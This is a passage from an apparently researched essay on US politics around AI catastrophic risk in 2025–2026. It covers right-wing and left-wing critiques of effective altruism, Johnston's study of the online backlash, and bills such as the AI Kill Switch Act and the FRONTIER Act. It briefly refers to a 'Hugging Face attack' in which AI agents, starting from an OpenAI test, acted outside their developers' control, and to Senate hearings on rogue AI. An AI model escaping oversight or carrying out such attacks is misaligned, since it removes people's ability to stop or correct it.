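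This resembles Gyauch-Lewis's complaint that effective altruists defer to a chosen elite, and Zuckerman's that planners can't know what distant generations need. But hostility to rule by experts has a long history on the right, and in 2023 Andreessen had already traced his enemies' ideas to Communism. Sankar also applied the argument selectively, since anyone who builds a technology that changes everybody's life and asks the government not to interfere is also making a large decision for other people.

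### The sources behind the right's investigations

The longer attacks that followed show more clearly where their authors got their ideas. The online researcher who writes as DataRepublican published an essay the night before releasing a map of the effective altruist network. The essay begins with right-wing X users who suspected a campaign behind Coxon's resignation, and credits Kevin Bass with tracing the money to non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

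DataRepublican mainly argues that effective altruists value lives equally across distance, time and sometimes species, so even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs every other consideration. By that reasoning, they might spend a billion dollars on preventing a future AI catastrophe instead of on children with malaria. DataRepublican says one effective altruist claimed that each year of failing to secure humanity's future forfeits 10^14 potential lives. That number probably comes from Bostrom, who gave it as the loss for each second of delay in settling space. Torres also uses Bostrom's numbers, which is the best evidence that both sides read the same longtermists and reacted separately.

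DataRepublican bases the objection itself on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who called the belief that planners could calculate the future a "pretense of knowledge", and on St Paul, who condemned doing evil so that good may come. DataRepublican writes that an effective altruist has "appointed himself the God in charge of the future". Hayek and St Paul are conventional conservative authorities, and this answer to longtermism doesn't depend on any AI ethicist. But it is too broad, because a government that refused to estimate future dangers couldn't prepare for a pandemic.

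The essay exaggerates when it says that effective altruists only need to show that the chance of extinction isn't zero. Some philosophers have explored that kind of reasoning, but Hubinger and others who publicly warned of the risk in 2026 estimated probabilities above 10%, which would worry even people who had never heard of longtermism.

The Dossier calls effective altruism "a secular cult". In 2023, Torres had described transhumanism as a secular religion, invented by atheists who wanted the hope that belief in God had given others, with AGI in the place of God. The similarity doesn't show that The Dossier borrowed from Torres, because Andreessen had compared the doomers to an apocalyptic sect nine days before Torres's article, and people had called the rationalists a cult for years before that. The objections also differ, since Torres fears what believers might do to living people for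 the sake of paradise, while The Dossier objects that they replace family, God and country with "utility". The New York Post's phrase "wacky cult", which AFP quotes, is too generic to trace to a source.

The Dossier's eugenics argument shows why the test needs its first condition. Torres began a series on eugenics on 23 January 2023 with a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 (Torres 2023, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*). The Dossier instead starts with Singer's view that newborn infants don't have the same claim to life as self-aware people, and argues that judging human value by cognition "skates very closely along eugenics lines".

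These are different claims about different people. The TESCREAL paper doesn't present Singer as a founder or leading member of any of its seven ideologies, and it focuses on race, intelligence and attempts to improve the human stock. The Dossier's complaint is part of the dispute over abortion and the dignity of disabled people. Christian conservatives and disability activists protested against Singer's views when Princeton appointed him in 1999, long before anyone coined the term TESCREAL. His position on infants is a fair subject for criticism, but it has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape their developers' control.

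The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, tried to prove there was a premeditated effort to win support for slowing AI. Its investigation links the main figures through donations, former jobs, marriages, past relationships and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. For example, the founder of METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has had an account there since 2014. The Review also notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts, and that three accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes, including one belonging to a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI.

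The interview does show preparation, but people who plan to make a serious accusation often speak to a newspaper first. Shared employers and forum accounts show that AI safety is a small, closely connected field, which nobody disputes. The investigation also overreaches on some details, such as by saying that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark. It concedes that the proposed slowdown "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", so it objects to the advocates' methods and supposed motives.

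The names Gebru and Torres and the word TESCREAL do not appear in The Stanford Review's investigation, Sankar's published remarks, or Curi and Caputo's account of the memo, which isn't itself public. They are also absent from the passages in which The Dossier and DataRepublican make their case against effective altruism. The New Republic and Talking Points Memo didn't supply the campaign's arguments either, because they published their criticism after the campaign had begun.

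The lack of citations doesn't rule out influence. A conservative might prefer not to cite Gebru because many of his readers would regard her as an opponent, and ideas that circulate on social media for three years lose their authors' names. But these writers readily cite their sources, including Hayek, Singer, St Paul and one another, and Sacks credited Weiss-Blatt. If the TESCREAL paper had been important to the campaign, somebody would probably have quoted it, if only to say that even the left agreed.

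### Johnston's study of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading the attacks on X. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises the leading AI companies over safety, so he has a stake in the result. He searched for keywords with AI tools, collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

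Johnston found that versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned. He attributes much of the activity to overlapping groups of accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. They include Leading the Future, two other groups that oppose regulation, Andreessen's venture firm and the *All-In* podcast. The White House itself shared the Pentagon's post.

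Other busy accounts, including that of Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left. Johnston names Jim Stewartson, who makes the ethicists' argument that fears about safety are industry hype. That argument appeared in the same weeks as the right's attacks, but both were about the same news, so the timing doesn't show that the right borrowed it. Johnston also reports no contact between Stewartson and the industry's accounts.

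The study is useful evidence about who was loudest, but Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks, so he can't say what share of all critics had ties to the industry. His keywords and categories also affected what he found, and AI tools can misread sarcasm or count a tweet as an attack when it quotes one to reject it. X was also only part of the campaign, which included a private memo and television interviews.

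Timing is also weak evidence of coordination. A resignation thread with 173 million views would produce a burst of hostile posts even if nobody organised it. Johnston and The Stanford Review both find financial or personal ties among people who spoke up within days of each other, and infer a campaign. If such ties discredit one side's message, they discredit the other's too. Johnston partly accepts this, writing that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism and that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets".

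### Why "woke" is the wrong word for a borrowed critique

One of Johnston's nine categories, the accusation that the AI safety movement is "woke", is hard to reconcile with the idea that the right copied Gebru and Torres. Conservatives use "woke" for what they regard as excessive concern with racism and other forms of discrimination, whereas Gebru and Torres accuse the movement of indifference to racism and of descent from eugenics. The movement can't easily be guilty of both, at least if the critics mean the same people and the same conduct.

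Each side can cite the same survey. Forlini reports that in a 2024 poll of effective altruists, 70% leaned left, 75% were white and nearly 69% were men. Conservatives on social media quote effective altruists who favour open borders or consider gender a social construct. Critics on the left see a mostly white and male group deciding what counts as humanity's interest. Both descriptions may be accurate, since someone can vote for Democrats and still ignore biased hiring software, but the two sides want opposite remedies. Gebru wants AI companies to do more about discrimination, while the Trump administration ordered federal agencies in 2025 to avoid models that it considered woke.

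The charge of being woke would fit Gebru better than Yudkowsky. Andreessen put ethicists and doomers on one list of enemies in 2023, and anyone who follows him can call AI safety woke without distinguishing between the two groups. A conservative writer also gains little by citing AI ethics scholars as allies, because the administration's supporters want to get rid of the rules those scholars spent years demanding.

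## Whether catastrophic-risk advocates had allies in either party, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, almost nobody in government in Washington was willing to vote for catastrophic-risk advocates' proposals, which was the worst harm that attacks from left and right could have done to them. By the end of November 2026, members of both parties were sponsoring bills against AI catastrophes, but the main House bills were still waiting for a floor vote.

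### What counts as an ally

A politician can help a cause with one sentence in a speech or by risking a career for it. Three tests, each harder to pass than the one before, separate such cases:

- An officeholder publicly names catastrophic risk from AI as a reason to act.
- The officeholder sponsors or votes for a measure against that risk.
- The officeholder does so against the wishes of party leaders.

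The Republican leaders are mainly Trump and his White House, while the Democratic leaders are those in Congress or, in a state, the governor. A senator who objects only to data centres' electricity use fails the first test, even if the advocates welcome the senator's support.

"Catastrophic" also covers smaller harms in Congress than it does for many advocates. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill that sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm has to come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts without meaningful human oversight. A member of Congress can therefore pass the first test without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

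| Period | Party | Names the risk | Acts against it | Defies party leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Democrats | A few, mostly in the states | Scott Wiener in California, Alex Bores in New York | Wiener, after Newsom vetoed his first bill |
| January to May 2025 | Republicans | No clear case | No clear case | No clear case |
| June 2025 to mid-July 2026 | Democrats | Richard Blumenthal, Lori Trahan, Bernie Sanders (an independent who sits with them) | Blumenthal in the Senate, legislators in California and New York | Sanders, in part |
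| June 2025 to mid-July 2026 | Republicans | Josh Hawley, Jay Obernolte | Hawley | Hawley |
| Since mid-July 2026 | Democrats | Ted Lieu, Sam Liccardo, Greg Casar | Lieu, Trahan | Seldom necessary, because leaders took up the subject |
| Since mid-July 2026 | Republicans | Hawley, Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran, Ted Cruz | Hawley, Obernolte, Moran | Hawley most clearly |

### The government's turn in early 2025

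On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rule for the largest models. Three weeks later, Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

Biden's Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to test models. The department kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working with it voluntarily. The advocates still had a government body that could test models, but they had lost the rule that entitled the government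 to information.

Because Trump acted by executive order, no roll call shows how many Democrats would have defended the safety agenda. Their record suggests few would have made it a priority. In 2023 Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators. The working group he formed published a report in 2024 recommending at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said of his colleagues' work, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

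In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that Schumer's decision to keep the press and public out of the forums helped to kill legislation, because few people outside the room understood the proposals or why Congress should act. Both have testified to Congress on technology policy, and they had objected to the closed forums at the time. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

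The bills that failed under Schumer included protections against deceptive AI in elections, safeguards for high-risk systems and rules on personal data. AI ethicists wanted laws of this kind, so they did little better in the Senate than catastrophic-risk advocates did. Democrats had passed little on either present or future harms, so they had not put present harms first.

State legislators were the advocates' most active allies in early 2025. Wiener introduced SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, in January, and Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly in March.

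### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped California and New York from enforcing Wiener's and Bores's bills even if they passed. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz. She then abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against it.

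The vote count makes the opposition look more united than it was, since Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once he had lost. Blackburn and Republican governors opposed the moratorium, which the White House wanted, for reasons that had little to do with the advocates' warnings about catastrophic risk. Blackburn was worried about children online and about musicians, whom a Tennessee law protects from AI copies of their voices. The governors objected to losing their states' powers.

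Even so, the vote left the states free to legislate, which helped the advocates more than most speeches about extinction did. The advocates could therefore gain from votes cast by people who didn't share their fears.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed the order, and by June 2026 it had run into difficulties in court.

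The dispute over state laws put critics of the Bletchley summit and people close to the safety movement on the same side. In June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes two opponents, the AFL-CIO and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, had signed the 2023 letter complaining about Bletchley's focus on remote risks. Carson also helps run a political fund financed by safety advocates. Both gave much the same reason for opposing the freeze, that states had protected people while Congress stalled.

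### Laws and bills before the Hugging Face attack

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. In December Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, also a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois later passed a frontier safety law too.

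These Democrats most clearly passed the second test, because they enacted laws. Wiener also passed the third, because he returned to the subject after his own party's governor had vetoed his earlier bill.

In September 2025, Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to the Energy Department before release for testing that covers loss of control. Hawley proposed this condition on releasing new models while his own party's president was removing such conditions, so he passes all three tests. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

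Sanders is harder to classify. He repeats the extinction warnings, and his data-centre bill with Ocasio-Cortez goes further than Democratic leaders have. But the bill covers jobs and electricity prices as well as safety, so a member's vote for it wouldn't show which concern had persuaded them.

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, had a wider range of supporters but less force. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed. So did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. None of these three held office, so their signatures are evidence of sympathy among well-known people in both parties, but not of votes in Congress.

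The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan was a bipartisan House proposal that addressed catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check every six months whether they were complying, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. In return, states would lose their power over how developers build models, which critics quoted by Broadband Breakfast consider the most important part for safety.

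### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two bipartisan bills appeared in the House. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover any system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and had earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to stop the system. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

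The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, and covers systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in an OpenAI test, with a model the company hadn't released.

Adam Thierer of R Street, the think tank that had organised a coalition letter against SB 1047, raised other objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. That could happen with any standard, and legislators could respond by raising it. He also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. This objection is more damaging, because the department would have to consult other officials while the agents were still at work.

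The second bill was Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which carried over the safety provisions of the June draft. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks. Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan were among its five original cosponsors.

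Obernolte doesn't resemble either camp's picture of a doomer. He has a graduate degree in AI and made his fortune in video games. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that Trump has endorsed him several times and that he voted against certifying the 2020 election. He passes the first two tests, but the third is doubtful. His bill would override state laws, as the White House wants, offering the president's allies part of what they asked for in exchange for federal rules.

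The FRONTIER Act may lose its bipartisan support over this exchange. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports Trahan's office as saying that the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. After the midterms, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress required an audit every year, for example, California could still require one every six months, whereas a federal maximum would cancel California's rule. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

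In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. On the same day, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, who promised internal controls and outside auditors. He had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax 15 days earlier. The accord included some of the language the advocates wanted but imposed no legal obligations.

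Advocates did find it easier to get meetings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares their fears, gives an example in his newsletter, thezvi. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had arranged to see one representative in Washington, and about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do.

Mowshowitz also reproduces an observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, where Hawley displayed a slide on the Hugging Face attack. Kokotajlo and the president of METR testified. According to the observer, every senator present wanted tougher liability for developers and new legislation, and one asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The observer was delighted, and senators who attend such a hearing are probably more worried about rogue AI than those who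 don't. But the account suggests that Republicans could still discuss the subject seriously after the White House began attacking the people who raised it.

Greg Casar of Texas is the convert most relevant to left-wing criticism of AI safety because he chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left of the House Democrats. Mowshowitz credits Yudkowsky and Soares's book with convincing Casar that AI might cause extinction.

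Day's article in The American Conservative shows that agreeing with the advocates had become uncomfortable on the right. Trump had accused Amodei of promoting "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Day saw a consensus forming among conservatives that the advocates' fears were foolish or worse, and wrote that his own view put him at odds with the magazine's executive director. He also argued that conservatives had a practical reason to stay in the debate, because if the danger proved real, they wouldn't want all the known solutions to come from the left. Day dissented from the emerging consensus, but he isn't an ally under the definition used here because he can't vote on a bill.

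### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was prominent in the campaign, but mostly because of its present effects. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. WilmerHale found that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

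Two groups of donors had fought over AI regulation, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares their results. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. When the count was published, 41 of its 48 candidates had won and two races were undecided.

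Leading the Future's success rate is higher partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and found that super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve decided by the next morning. Her count combines the two industries, so it doesn't measure opposition to AI regulation alone.

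Public First and Leading the Future competed most directly in Bores's Manhattan primary in June. Bores, one of the advocates' best-known allies, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

Through Public First, donors worried about catastrophe also helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Rutinel, who won a seat in Congress, was known as one of the architects of Colorado's AI law, which dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. AI ethicists accuse safety advocates of neglecting present harms of this kind.

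Soon afterwards, House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he said he wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before January. Moran and two Democrats launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members had joined by the end of November. By December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) was describing the party's plans for the next Congress. But Democrats have to divide their time between catastrophic risk, data centres, surveillance and a scandal over chip sales to China, and Schumer's spokeswoman promised legislation on national security, workers and consumers together.

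The Democrats will also need Republican votes. If every member votes, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", but he hadn't yet agreed on a bill with Klobuchar.

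### Voters of both parties

Republican politicians are further from the advocates than Republican voters are. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found the same year that roughly nine in ten Democrats and eight in ten Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. The Gallup question combined safety with data security, so some respondents may have had only data security in mind.

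David Shor, who runs the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, published newer figures after Coxon's resignation, and Mowshowitz quotes them. 64% of the voters his firm polled thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses within ten years. Shor reported that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after pollsters reminded them of the risk from China.

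However, the opinions people give pollsters don't decide many votes. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, although its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. A Republican can therefore disagree with most of his voters about AI and lose little support. By November that had begun to change. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

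### What the double critique caused

The 2024 election is the simplest explanation for the change in federal AI policy in 2025. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's AI order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. That complaint fits the order's rules on discrimination better than its reporting rule for dangerous models, so catastrophic-risk advocates probably lost the reporting rule partly because it was in the same order as the rules the ethicists had won.

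The administration's main public reason for rejecting limits was competition with China. But that competition also led members of both parties to support tighter chip export controls, which Amodei wants. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that three such measures were about to enter the annual defence bill. "Beat China" did poorly as an election slogan, according to a Republican lobbyist in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

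Industry money gives Republicans a reason to be careful. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the 2026 campaign, mainly to Republicans. But the super PAC Leading the Future began only in August 2025, seven months after the repeal.

FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 and embarrassed the many Democrats who had taken his donations. The collapse alone can't explain much, since Biden gave the advocates their reporting rule less than a year later.

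The advocates' own demands affected their political support more visibly than the AI ethics critique did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, while that critique persisted. The biggest change was in the bill, which now relied on disclosure. By then a federal retreat had also given California a stronger reason to act, so the bill's content may not fully explain the different outcome. Advocates had made themselves harder to support in other ways too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent safety experts whose main complaints about their own field were that it was too insular and argued too theoretically.

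Compared with these causes, the right-wing critique mattered mainly because of who held it. Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024 and Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI, which brought their arguments into government. The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism can't have caused the repeal, which came 20 months earlier. It could have discouraged Republicans from joining the advocates afterwards, and Day's discomfort suggests it had some such effect, though it didn't silence Hawley, Obernolte or Moran.

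### Whether AI ethics criticism cost the advocates Democratic votes

The best evidence that the ethicists' distraction argument swayed Democrats would be a case in which one planned to support a bill on catastrophic risk, then changed position and cited that argument as the reason. Staff emails or interviews could reveal such a case. Failing that, researchers could check whether Democrats who work closely with AI ethics groups were less likely to vote for a given bill than Democrats from similar districts who don't. They could also run an experiment in which congressional staff judge a safety bill after reading either the distraction argument or an unrelated text.

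Nobody appears to have published any of these. The nearest case is Lofgren, who cited ethics scholars when she opposed SB 1047. But she represented part of Silicon Valley, and there is no evidence that she would otherwise have supported the bill.

Many Democrats also reportedly disliked the advocates. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico about effective altruists (EAs) that "in DC, on the left they think EAs are the devil." The official spoke anonymously and didn't mention a bill or a vote. The dislike could have come from AI ethicists, but it could as easily have come from Bankman-Fried's fraud or the movement's billionaires.

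Progressives have been among the advocates' most prominent supporters. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Casar took his fears from Yudkowsky's book. After the midterms, Casar called for protecting Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", combining the ethicists' complaint about power with the advocates' complaint about survival. This support suggests that ethics criticism did not lose the advocates many Democratic votes, since any loss should be greatest among progressives, who share the ethicists' concerns about discrimination and corporate power and are the most likely to have read them.
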